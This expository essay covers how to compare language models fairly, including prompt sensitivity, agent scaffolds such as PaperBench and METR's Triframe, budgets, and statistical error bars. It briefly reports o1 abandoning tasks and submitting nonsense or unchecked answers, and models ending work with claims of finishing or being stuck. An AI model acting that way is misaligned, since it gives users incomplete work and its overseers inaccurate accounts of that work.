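The best-known measurements of prompt sensitivity come from older, weaker models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. In an extreme case, these changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a freely available Meta model, by 76 points on one task. With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the typical gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points.

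The format could also change which model won. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would put the other model ahead by at least 2 points. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so a tester could not solve the problem by using one good format for every model.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many tests look for an answer in one exact form, or check which option the model rates as most probable, and can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently. Hua and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the prompts for six benchmarks and scored the answers both with these rules and with another AI model as judge. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to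 90% under the rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four small models also became far more consistent across prompts, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30, where 1 means the same order every time.

This is a strong result for the science questions, and human markers largely agreed with the AI judge, though the wording of the judge's own prompt matters too. But wording still affected the results elsewhere. On the hardest multiple-choice test, the ranking of the same four models was fairly unstable under the AI judge, with a correlation of 0.50. When people marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts. Even when the average score is stable, many individual answers can switch between right and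 wrong, and this matters to a user who needs one answer to fix one bug.

Scoring by rigid rules still causes trouble with recent models. In *Omanic* (2026), a test of multi-step reasoning, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step improved its multiple-choice answers but lowered its score on open questions, because the scoring program failed to find the answer in the longer text. The same request raised Sonnet 4.5's multiple-choice score from 51% to 76% and made its responses about 17 times as long. The model was doing much more work, so a gain that large is not a scoring quirk.

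The version of o1 that OpenAI sold to developers left out Markdown, the symbols that many programs turn into headings and bullet points, unless the developer's message began with the words "Formatting re-enabled". o3-mini did the same, and Willison wrote in *OpenAI reasoning models* that he had taken its plain output for a bug. Omitting that one line could therefore make an answer look worse to a human judge even if its content was the same.

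If wording matters, the obvious remedy is to try several prompts and keep the best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how reliably this identifies the best prompt. They wrote 20 prompts for school maths problems and 20 for multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and ran them on three small open models. In each of five rounds, they drew a new random sample of 50 questions, tried all 20 prompts on it and noted which did best. The models always produced the most probable next piece of text, which removed most of the randomness from their answers.

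On average, the prompt that won most often came first in only two of the five rounds, or 40%. Even that figure overstates how stable the winner was, because the most frequent winner must win at least one round in five. Pairs of rounds had the same winner only about 13% of the time. Using 200 questions instead of 50 raised the 40% only to 43%. The clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom, but several good ones were so close together that the choice of questions decided which came first.

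The maths results of the experiment may be unreliable, because the selected prompts scored only 23% to 37%, while a newer and smaller model scored 80% with a plain prompt on the same benchmark in Aali and colleagues' tests. Perhaps the scoring missed correct answers, or the prompts cut the model's working short. But the multiple-choice results, where the scores look normal, were no more stable.

### Which prompts to use in a comparison

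Suppose that a tester tries four prompts on two models, with so many questions that chance plays no part.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 58% |
| Question with "think step by step" | 68% | 76% |
| Long brief with a stated goal | 74% | 66% |
| Detailed instructions on method | 60% | 64% |
| **Average** | **68%** | **66%** |

A tester who gives both models the plain question will report that A is better by 12 points. One who finds the best prompt for each model will compare A's 74% with B's 76% and choose B. One who averages over all four prompts will choose A, by 2 points. A tester who uses the same prompt for both models can also choose B, if that prompt is "think step by step".

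Aali and colleagues got similar results on medical calculations. With the plain prompt, o3-mini led Claude by 13 points. With the best of five prompts for each model, Claude led 35.3% to 34.7%, too small a lead to mean much. On average across the five prompts, o3-mini led 34.1% to 29.1%.

Using the same prompt for both models takes little work and is easy to repeat, and once the prompt is fixed, the tester can't adjust it to help a favorite. It is also the right test for a company that wants to know what will happen if it swaps one model for another and changes nothing else. The weakness is that whoever wrote the prompt had some model in mind, so the prompt may suit that model better.

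*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) argues for finding the best prompt for each model, because companies that build products tune their prompts anyway and need to know how a model performs after tuning. The researchers used an automatic method to improve the prompts for five models on eight tasks, and the order of the models changed a great deal. The average correlation between the rankings before and after tuning was 0.23, roughly what results when four of the ten pairs of models swap places. The researchers tested no reasoning models, and they ran the tuning only once, so some of the swaps may be luck of the kind that Du and colleagues found.

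This policy is fair only if both models get equal effort. In the table above, a tester who tunes the prompt for A and gives B the plain question will find A ahead by 16 points, and one who does the reverse will find B ahead by 6. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows the same problem in rankings of embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that a program can compare them. Giving one model its best prompt and the rest their default prompts moved that model up the ranking. The tester should also choose the prompts on one set of questions and report scores on another, or chance will inflate the winning prompt's score.

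Averaging over many prompts avoids depending on one lucky or unlucky choice, and it is a good guide for people who type whatever comes to mind. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Mizrahi and colleagues used this method on 20 models and 39 tasks, with 6.5 million test items, and found that paraphrasing an instruction could change the order of the models. But an average depends on which prompts go into it, and doing badly on prompts that a practised user would never write lowers a model's average.

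For most people choosing between o1 and Claude, the most useful comparison was between the two models with the best prompt for each, because a daily user soon learns what works. Few of them compared the models this way. Someone who had used Claude for months and then tried o1 for an afternoon was comparing practised prompting with a first attempt, which favoured Claude. If Hylak wrote his full briefs only for o1, his later verdict had the opposite bias. It would have been fairer, and little extra work, to give both models the same full brief and ask Claude to reason step by step before answering.

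## Choosing the agent software and the budget

In a chat window, the user runs the model's code and pastes any error message back. A scaffold, such as the AI Safety Institutes' software, does this automatically. It passes the model's commands to the computer and the results back to the model until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

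Each part of this loop can suit one model better than another. Some scaffolds use a model's built-in function calling, while others have the model write its commands in a marked block of text. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used marked blocks for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 because it was running a copy hosted by another company and did not know how DeepSeek's own version handled function calls. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), built-in function calling might have produced better commands.

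The instructions can also favour one model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that an instruction not to guess in one test of web research lowered the scores of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes gave no answer even after finding the information it needed. They also found that a program many scaffolds use to connect to different companies' models did not at first support GPT-5's reasoning. Faults like these can go unnoticed and make a model look worse than it is.

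For o1 and Claude, the rule for stopping seems to have mattered a great deal.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI in April 2025, tested this directly. It had AI agents repeat the experiments in 20 recent machine-learning papers, writing all the code from scratch. The agents could browse the web but could not look at the original code. Each attempt had up to 12 hours and the use of a graphics processor. A fresh machine then ran the code, and o3-mini marked the outcome against a long checklist written with one of the paper's authors. The score is the share of the checklist that the agent met, with more weight on the important items. People with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, taking the best of three attempts.

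The main scaffold, BasicAgent, runs the model in a simple loop. The model can run commands and Python code, browse the web, read long files a page at a time, and end the task at any point. In early trials, models often stopped much too soon, and o1 was especially prone to attempting the whole task in one huge message full of code. Starace and colleagues rewrote the instructions and relabelled the tool for submitting work as a tool for ending the task. In the full test, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still often stopped early, with a message that it had either finished or met a problem it could not solve.

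The second scaffold, IterativeAgent, has no tool for ending the task, so the model must keep working until time runs out. It also prompts the model at every turn to take only the next step. Both models attempted every paper three times in each scaffold, with o1 set to high reasoning effort.

| | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 21.0% ± 0.8 | 16.1% ± 0.1 |
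| o1 | 13.2% ± 0.3 | 24.4% ± 0.7 |
| **Leader** | **Claude by 7.8 points** | **o1 by 8.3 points** |

Changing the scaffold moved the gap by 16.1 points, about twice the size of either lead. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Claude's lead in BasicAgent is about 9 standard errors from zero, and o1's lead in IterativeAgent is about 12. But these errors only cover how much the scores vary when the same agents attempt the same papers again, not the far larger effect of choosing a different scaffold. Testing with only one of the two scaffolds would therefore have produced a statistically strong result that reversed with the other scaffold.

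Starace and colleagues name Claude in their abstract as the best agent they tested, with a score of 21.0%, because BasicAgent was their main setup. OpenAI had no commercial reason to prefer that result, so it was not picking a scaffold to make its own model look better.

The reversal was spread across many papers. Claude had the higher average on 15 of the 20 papers with BasicAgent, and o1 had the higher average on 16 with IterativeAgent. The lead switched from Claude to o1 on 11 papers and never switched the other way. On a paper about predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update, Claude led by 23 points with BasicAgent and trailed by 10 with IterativeAgent.

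The checklists assess whether the agent wrote the right code, whether that code ran, and whether the results matched the paper's. Nearly all of the change came from the items on writing code. On those items, Claude led by 35.4% to 19.5% in BasicAgent, and o1 led by 43.3% to 27.5% in IterativeAgent. For code that ran, o1 was ahead in both scaffolds, but it did no better in IterativeAgent than in BasicAgent, and neither model scored above 6% in these 12-hour runs. Almost nothing that either model produced matched the papers' results.

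Starace and colleagues think that IterativeAgent's instructions suit OpenAI's reasoning models better than they suit Claude. They also suspect that Claude could beat o1's 24.4% in a version of BasicAgent that only removed the option of stopping early. That is possible but somewhat doubtful, because Claude was the one model that did not often stop early, so it had less to gain from the change, and it would need another 3.4 points to match o1. IterativeAgent changed both the stopping rule and the instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment which change helped o1 or which one hurt Claude. The instruction to work in small steps is the likelier cause of Claude's loss, since it seems unlikely that extra time alone lowered its score by 5 points.

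o1 did not make much use of the extra time either. When Starace and colleagues let it run for 36 hours, its average over the 20 papers rose only to 26.0%, and on the four papers they followed hour by hour, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. o1 probably benefited from getting past the point where it would have quit, and not from working through the night.

Even in its worse scaffold, each of the two models scored higher than any other model in the test. The next best was o3-mini, which scored 8.5% in IterativeAgent.

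### Agents tailored to one model

METR had already run into this problem with o1-preview. It found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but could not say with confidence how much more o1-preview might be able to do. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities and Limitations* (2025), the best public model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview matched it only in scaffolds adapted to o1-preview, where it advised other agents. o1-preview was good at planning and at writing code in a single step, but it was poor at using tools and responding to feedback in basic scaffolds.

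This may explain some of the disagreement between users. People who pasted files into a chat window were asking for a plan or one large piece of code, which o1-preview did well. But it was bad at using tools and reacting to the results, which people working through an agent in a code editor needed it to do.

In January 2025, METR reported on the October Sonnet and a pre-release version of o1, using 77 tasks. In METR's baseline agent, Claude matched about one hour of human work and o1 slightly less. After METR tailored the agent software to o1, o1 matched about two hours. Here too, the choice of agent software changed which model looked better.

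Elicitation means adapting the prompts and scaffold to a model so that its results reflect what it can do. METR does this on a separate development set of tasks, as the AI Safety Institutes did.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later METR paper, describes the scaffolds used for the two models. Claude ran in Modular, where the model writes one command, sees the output and writes the next. o1 ran in Triframe because it seemed to struggle with tools, feedback and acting as an agent in general. At each step in Triframe, the model writes a plan, three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It then rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average.

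Triframe presents the task in a form that suits o1, but it also gives o1 a lot of extra computation, because the model writes a plan and six commands, and rates all six, before each action. Claude might have benefited from this too, but Kwa and colleagues ran it only in Modular, so their comparison cannot settle the question. However, METR found that DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also did badly in Modular and significantly better in Triframe, so the advantage of Triframe is not confined to models like o1.

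Even with its own scaffold, o1 tended to give up. Kwa and colleagues read 32 of its failed runs and found that in 16 of them, it abandoned the task partway and submitted either nonsense or an answer it had not checked. GPT-4, an older model, did this in 8 of 31 failed runs. Kwa and colleagues note that o1 may have given up more often because the tasks it failed were harder, but the pattern fits what happened in PaperBench.

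METR also tried both models on six tasks from its own software project. The project's maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, as they would grade a colleague's work. o1 averaged 0.875 to Claude's 0.45 on one task, Claude averaged 1.0 to o1's 0.85 on another, and both scored zero on the other four. Six tasks are far too few to show whether tailored o1's lead in January would carry over to real work, but the results show no sign of a large gap.

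Whether tailoring is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. METR wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous, and a scaffold that the model handles badly could hide that. But someone choosing a model inside an existing code editor has to use the editor's scaffold, so the result in a general-purpose scaffold is probably the better guide for them.

A general claim that one model is better requires equal effort on the scaffold for each, as it does with prompts. But effort is hard to measure, and nobody can prove that a scaffold can't be improved. METR acknowledges that it spent less time on DeepSeek-V3 than on other models. In PaperBench, o1 scores 24.4% and Claude 21.0% when each is judged by the scaffold in which it scored higher. That comparison favours o1 somewhat, because IterativeAgent was designed to stop models from quitting early, a fault that o1 had and Claude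 mostly did not.

### Attempts, money and time

Testers also have to decide how much work each model may do, including how much reasoning effort it uses. In PaperBench, o1 ran at its high setting, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no such setting. Kapoor and colleagues compared no reasoning with high reasoning for two Claude models, and low with high for OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs. A score for a reasoning model therefore means little unless the tester states the setting. Stating the setting still doesn't account for every difference. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) warns that the exact scores of the o1 that people use may vary slightly with system updates, the final parameters and the system prompt.

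There is also no single way to give two models the same budget. Suppose a slow model solves 50% of tasks per attempt, and each attempt takes 10 minutes and costs $1. A fast model solves 30%, and each attempt takes 2 minutes and costs 60 cents.

| Each model gets | Slow model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| $3 | 87.5% (3 attempts) | 83.2% (5 attempts) |
| 10 minutes | 50.0% (1 attempt) | 83.2% (5 attempts) |

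The slow model wins clearly with equal attempts and narrowly with equal money, but loses badly with equal time. The table assumes that every task is equally hard for a given model, that attempts are independent, and that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

Allowing each model the same number of attempts makes sense when someone has to read every answer, because reading five answers may take longer than waiting for one. Spending the same amount of money on each model suits a company that runs thousands of tasks and checks the results automatically. Allowing each model the same amount of time suits a programmer who is waiting for the answer, although running several attempts at once removes much of the wait.

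METR's tests show how much extra attempts can help when results are easy to check. On a set of AI research problems, METR ran DeepSeek-V3 for half an hour at a time and kept the best result. With 32 runs, or 16 hours in total, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as o1 did with one hour, though o1 was far ahead when both had the same amount of time. METR left out one problem because models often scored well on it by guessing lucky numbers, and keeping the best of many runs would have rewarded that luck.

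This method works less well without a reliable score to choose by. A programmer with no automatic test for a bug fix would have to examine all 32 attempts, and most people would give up long before finishing.

Models given equal limits may not use them equally. o1 and Claude both had 12 hours in BasicAgent, but o1 often stopped early. METR also limited tokens, allowing DeepSeek-V3 up to 2 million per run. Triframe uses tokens on commands that it never runs, so under the same token limit a model gets fewer actions in Triframe than in a simpler scaffold. In later tests, METR allowed OpenAI's o3 16 million tokens and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million. A METR staff member did not expect a larger budget to help much, because the agents' performance seemed to level off early, but added that this view might be out of date.

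Cost also limits how many scaffolds a tester can try. Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour o1 run in IterativeAgent cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Three runs of all 20 would cost about $24,000, plus nearly $4,000 for marking. They also wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet but could not finish because Anthropic limited how quickly they could send requests.

For a buyer, price can matter more than a small lead in accuracy. On a test of scientific data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% and cost about a fifth as much. Many buyers would be better off with o4-mini, even though a ranking by accuracy puts GPT-5 first.

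### Newer models

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. They found that earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. Most published comparisons had therefore mixed differences between models with differences between scaffolds.

Using one scaffold for every model removes that problem, but it does not make the comparison neutral. Both PaperBench results came from a shared scaffold, and they still disagreed. Testing every model in several scaffolds is safer. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models. Each model had to turn 30 machine-learning papers into code, and GPT-5.5 then checked, without running the code, whether it followed the papers' specifications. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for three of the models.

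| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | 27.2 | 26.8 | 15.0 |
| PaperCoder | 30.1 | 24.1 | 25.6 |
| OpenHands | 27.7 | 28.2 | 24.3 |

BasicAgent follows the design of the PaperBench scaffold. PaperCoder takes the model through fixed stages of planning, analysis and coding. OpenHands is a general software agent that writes code, runs it and reacts to the errors. Claude and DeepSeek are nearly tied in BasicAgent and OpenHands, but Claude leads by 6 points in PaperCoder. The gap between DeepSeek and Gemini varies much more, from a DeepSeek lead of nearly 12 points in BasicAgent to a slight Gemini lead in PaperCoder.

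Hu and colleagues suggest that PaperCoder's fixed stages help weaker models organise the work but get in the way of stronger models, which already have good strategies. This fits the results for Gemini, which gained about 11 points with PaperCoder, and DeepSeek, which lost about 3, but not Claude, which gained about 3. The fourth model, GPT-4o, gained nearly 12 points, but the better scaffold did not close its gap with Claude and DeepSeek, whose lowest scores were both above GPT-4o's best.

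The order of Claude and DeepSeek changed more sharply on some individual papers. On a paper about generating video, DeepSeek led 36.7 to 30.2 in BasicAgent, but Claude led 36.2 to 24.4 in PaperCoder. On a paper about a method for training image generators, Claude led 43.2 to 25.5 in BasicAgent, but DeepSeek led 36.3 to 31.9 in OpenHands. Each score comes from a single attempt, so chance may account for some of the reversals.

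## Measuring the noise

When one model beats another by 5 points on a benchmark, it may be better or the gap may be due to chance, and published results often don't show which. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointed out that AI developers tend to print the highest score in bold without testing whether chance could explain the lead. Miller worked at Anthropic and wrote the paper two weeks after the company released the October Sonnet. Most of the paper's methods are standard in other sciences. They can be applied to o1 and Claude because the US AI Safety Institute published its scores task by task.

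### Two sources of chance

Chance affects a score in two ways. Another equally suitable set of questions might have been easier or harder for a given model, and a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first effect data noise and the second prediction noise. Wang measures each by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the two add up to the total variance.

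Rerunning the same test measures only the prediction noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. Every rerun will give 50 and 52. But each score has a standard error of 5 points, so another 100 questions of the same kind could easily put the first model ahead.

The proportions of the two kinds of noise differ from test to test. NIST's *New Report* describes two groups of reasoning questions on which a set of models averaged the same score, about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, but some questions were much harder for them than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the models were less consistent between attempts, but the questions were more similar in difficulty.

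Which noise to count depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions like them. Only prediction noise matters for the first, while both kinds of noise matter for the second. Someone choosing a model nearly always wants the second, because their own questions will differ from the benchmark's.

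### Why temperature 0 is no cure

One way to try to remove prediction noise is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each piece of text. At temperature 1, the model picks each piece with the probability it has calculated for it, while at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. The AI Safety Institutes used temperature 1, which had worked best in their trials.

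A model at temperature 0 can still give different answers to the same prompt. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is changes in how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the server. The batch size can change the order in which the software adds up numbers, and the order can affect the result because computers round. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that does the subtraction first gets 0.1. Most rounding differences are far smaller than this, but if two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues the answer from that word.

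Thinking Machines, an AI company, wrote software that always adds the numbers in the same order. *The Unseen Variable*, an article about the work, reports a test in which a large open model completed one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0. The ordinary software produced 80 different texts, and the new software produced the same text every time. Such variation between runs can affect scores as well as wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which accuracy at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across runs.

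Even perfect repeatability would not make a comparison more reliable. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, a single answer to a randomly chosen question has a variance of 1/4, made up of 1/12 from the choice of question and 1/6 from the sampling of the answer. At temperature 0, the model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance is still 1/4, but it all comes from the choice of question, so averaging several answers to each question no longer reduces it. On a real coding benchmark, Wang similarly found that lowering the temperature turned prediction noise into data noise and left the total about the same.

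Changing the temperature can also change the score. If the model's chance of being right varies evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1, its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The higher figure doesn't apply to someone who will run the model at temperature 1.

### Calculating the standard error

Take a test with n questions. Let sᵢ be the model's score on question i, and let m be its average score. If the model answered each question several times, sᵢ is the average of those attempts. Miller gives the standard error of m as:

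SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − m)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Σ means the sum over all the questions. If the model answers each question once and is either right or wrong, the formula is close to √[ m(1 − m) / n ]. The value the test is meant to estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of m roughly 95% of the time.

For two models, A and B, the simplest method treats their scores as if they came from separate tests:

Unpaired: SE(A − B) = √[ SE(A)² + SE(B)² ]

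This is the only method available to a reader who has just the two averages and their standard errors. But if both models answered the same questions, it overstates the noise, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores and does little to the gap. A paired comparison starts from the differences. Let dᵢ be A's score on question i minus B's, and let d be the average of these differences:

Paired: SE(A − B) = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

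The same result follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores on the individual questions:

Paired: SE(A − B) = √[ SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B) ]

A correlation of 1 means the models' scores rise and fall together from question to question, and 0 means they are unrelated. The higher the correlation, the more a tester gains from pairing.

Wang measured the gain from pairing and averaging on more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging many answers to each question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

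Wang also offers a rule of thumb that when each model answers each question once, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Among the companies' launch figures, a score of 49% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 2.2 points. The near-tie between o1 and the October Sonnet is therefore compatible with either model being ahead by about 4 points. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, o1's 12-point lead is 2.7 standard errors even by the unpaired method, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

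A tester can also get the standard error badly wrong by counting related questions as if they were independent. One test of school maths has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that fails one in English will probably fail it in French. To allow for this, add up sᵢ − m within each group of related questions and call the total for group g T_g. Except for a small correction, Miller's formula is then:

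Clustered: SE = √[ ΣT_g² ] / n

A paired comparison uses dᵢ − d in place of sᵢ − m. With Anthropic's models, grouping raised the standard error from 0.9 to 1.6 points on the maths test and from 0.4 to 1.3 on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

Repeated attempts at one task also form a group. The US institute had every model attempt each of 40 security exercises ten times. Treating these as 400 independent results would give a standard error of 2.4 points for o1. The institute averaged the attempts at each exercise first and got 7.1.

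### The 40 security exercises

The exercises come from Cybench, a benchmark based on professional hacking competitions, in which the competitor has to find a hidden piece of text. The average success rate of a single attempt was 34.5% for o1 and 29.8% for the October Sonnet, whose standard error was 6.9 points. o1's lead was therefore 4.7 points. How uncertain that lead is depends a great deal on the method:

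| Method | Standard error of the gap | 95% range for o1's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 9.9 points | −14.7 to 24.1 |
| Paired, if the correlation were 0.8 | 4.4 points | −4.0 to 13.4 |
| Paired, from the scores on each exercise | about 3 points | about −1 to 11 |

In the second row, the calculation is √(7.1² + 6.9² − 2 × 0.8 × 7.1 × 6.9) = 4.4. The real correlation was about 0.9, higher than the 0.8 used here, because the models mostly succeeded and failed on the same exercises. Both solved eight exercises on every attempt and neither ever solved 22 others, so only the remaining ten help show which model is better.

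One of those ten tasks, a cryptography problem called Permuted, accounts for 2.5 points of o1's 4.7-point lead. o1 solved it on all ten attempts, and Claude never solved it. Without Permuted, o1 would lead by 2.3 points. When so few tasks decide the result, even the paired standard error is only a rough guide. Wang suggests relying on this kind of calculation only with more than about 100 questions.

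The distinction Keller and colleagues make is useful here. If both models attempted the same 40 exercises again in the same agent software, sampling alone would typically move the gap by only about 1 point, so o1 was better at these exercises under these conditions. Someone choosing a model for security work would want to know whether it would also be better at 40 similar exercises, which is much less certain.

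With ten attempts at each exercise, o1 solved 18 at least once and Claude solved 14. o1 solved every exercise that Claude did, so their results differed on four exercises, all in o1's favour. McNemar's exact test is a simple test for pass-or-fail results like these, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes it in a free software package for comparing models. The test uses only the exercises on which the results differed and treats each one as the toss of a fair coin. The chance that all four tosses land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. By convention, researchers want a probability below 0.05, which would have taken six differences, all in o1's favour.

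The result still favours o1, though weakly. Three of the four exercises were ones that no other model in the test solved, and all three involved cryptography. Cryptography depends heavily on mathematics, so the result fits o1's large lead in competition mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about security work in general.

Chance can also explain why two sets of scores for the earlier models seem to disagree. In Epoch AI's Cybench results, the June Sonnet scored 8 points higher than o1-preview, while US AISI and UK AISI report nearly equal scores for the two models, 26.2% and 25.8%. With only 40 exercises and unpaired scores, an 8-point gap is about one standard error, so the two results do not really conflict.

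### Improving machine-learning programs

The US institute also used MLAgentBench, in which an agent must improve a machine-learning program. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the starting program or a simple baseline, and 1 means it matched the best human result. Claude averaged 0.486 per attempt and o1 averaged 0.477. The institute describes nine tasks, but these figures are exactly the averages of eight, so they evidently leave out the house-price prediction task.

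Claude had the higher average on five of the eight tasks and o1 on three. Claude's overall lead of 0.009 is much smaller than its paired standard error of 0.058. The size of the lead also depends on one task, speeding up a program that generates text with a language model, on which o1 scored 0.410 and Claude 0.087. Without that task, Claude's lead grows to 0.056, with a standard error of 0.039. This lead could still be due to chance, but it suggests that o1 came close to Claude's average largely because it was unusually strong on one task.

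o1 leads by 0.810 to 0.725 when only the best of ten attempts at each task is counted. On six of the eight tasks, o1's scores varied more between attempts than Claude's did, so its best attempt was further above its average. A user who could make several attempts, measure each result and keep the best would therefore have had some reason to prefer o1, unlike a user who made only one. But the unpaired standard error of the best-of-ten gap is 0.10, so this lead is no more secure than Claude's lead on the average attempt.

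### The same model tested twice

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a "null test", in which a tester compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured gap shows how large a difference the method can produce by itself. Kaplan uses the test to check whether extra training has changed a model's behaviour, but it works equally well for comparisons of ability.

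The institutes accidentally ran something close to a null test. They had tested the October Sonnet when it came out, a month before they reported on o1. NIST (2024), the government agency that housed the US institute, published a Cybench score of 26.5%. In December the same model scored 29.8%. That 3.3-point rise equals most of o1's lead and is about three times what sampling alone would typically produce. The changes the institutes made to their agent software for o1 may have helped Claude too.

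On MLAgentBench, Claude's average score on the eight tasks fell from 0.578 in November to 0.486 in December, a drop about ten times as large as its lead over o1. The June Sonnet's score also fell, from 0.441 to 0.300, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.310 to 0.236, so the cause was probably common to all the models. In November, an attempt could in theory last up to ten hours, and most finished within four. In December, the institute allowed more messages but only two hours of running time for the agent's commands. The time limit is a plausible cause, though the rules for submitting work had also changed.

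The December test ran all the models under the same rules, so these shifts do not directly undermine its comparison of o1 with Claude. But anyone who compared o1's December score with Claude's published November score would have found Claude about 0.10 ahead on MLAgentBench, whereas the December test found them level.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks that a paired comparison needs:

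n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the gap the tester wants to detect, and K is the number of attempts each model makes at each task. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's variance between attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The term ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' true success rates. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives a 5% risk of finding a gap between equally good models and an 80% chance of finding a real gap of size δ.

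The next table assumes that each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Then σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6, and ω² is 1/12. (Miller's own example puts ω² at 1/9, which seems to be a slip.)

| Comparison | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1 attempt per task | 9,800 tasks | 1,570 | 390 |
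| Paired, 1 attempt | 8,200 | 1,310 | 330 |
| Paired, 3 attempts | 3,800 | 610 | 150 |
| Paired, 10 attempts | 2,300 | 370 | 92 |
| Paired, unlimited attempts | 1,600 | 260 | 65 |

Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many tasks. Most benchmarks for AI agents have fewer than 1,000 tasks, so they can't reliably detect a 2-point gap, however carefully the tester runs them.

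Repeated attempts help a lot at first and then hardly at all, because they reduce only the prediction noise. For a 5-point gap, going from one attempt per task to ten lowers the number of tasks needed from 1,310 to 370, but no number of further attempts can bring it below 260. Repeating also takes more attempts in total, since ten attempts at each of 370 tasks make 3,700 per model, compared with 1,310 if every attempt is at a new task. So a tester should repeat tasks only after running out of new ones. Messing confirmed this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions first and then on different wordings.

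Cybench follows the same pattern. With one attempt at each exercise, the paired standard error of the gap between o1 and Claude would have been roughly 4.5 points. Ten attempts reduced it to about 3, and a thousand would reduce it only slightly further. If new exercises varied as much as the existing ones, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 120 exercises, three times as many as the benchmark has. This is fewer than one would expect from the table because largely the same exercises were easy or impossible for both models.

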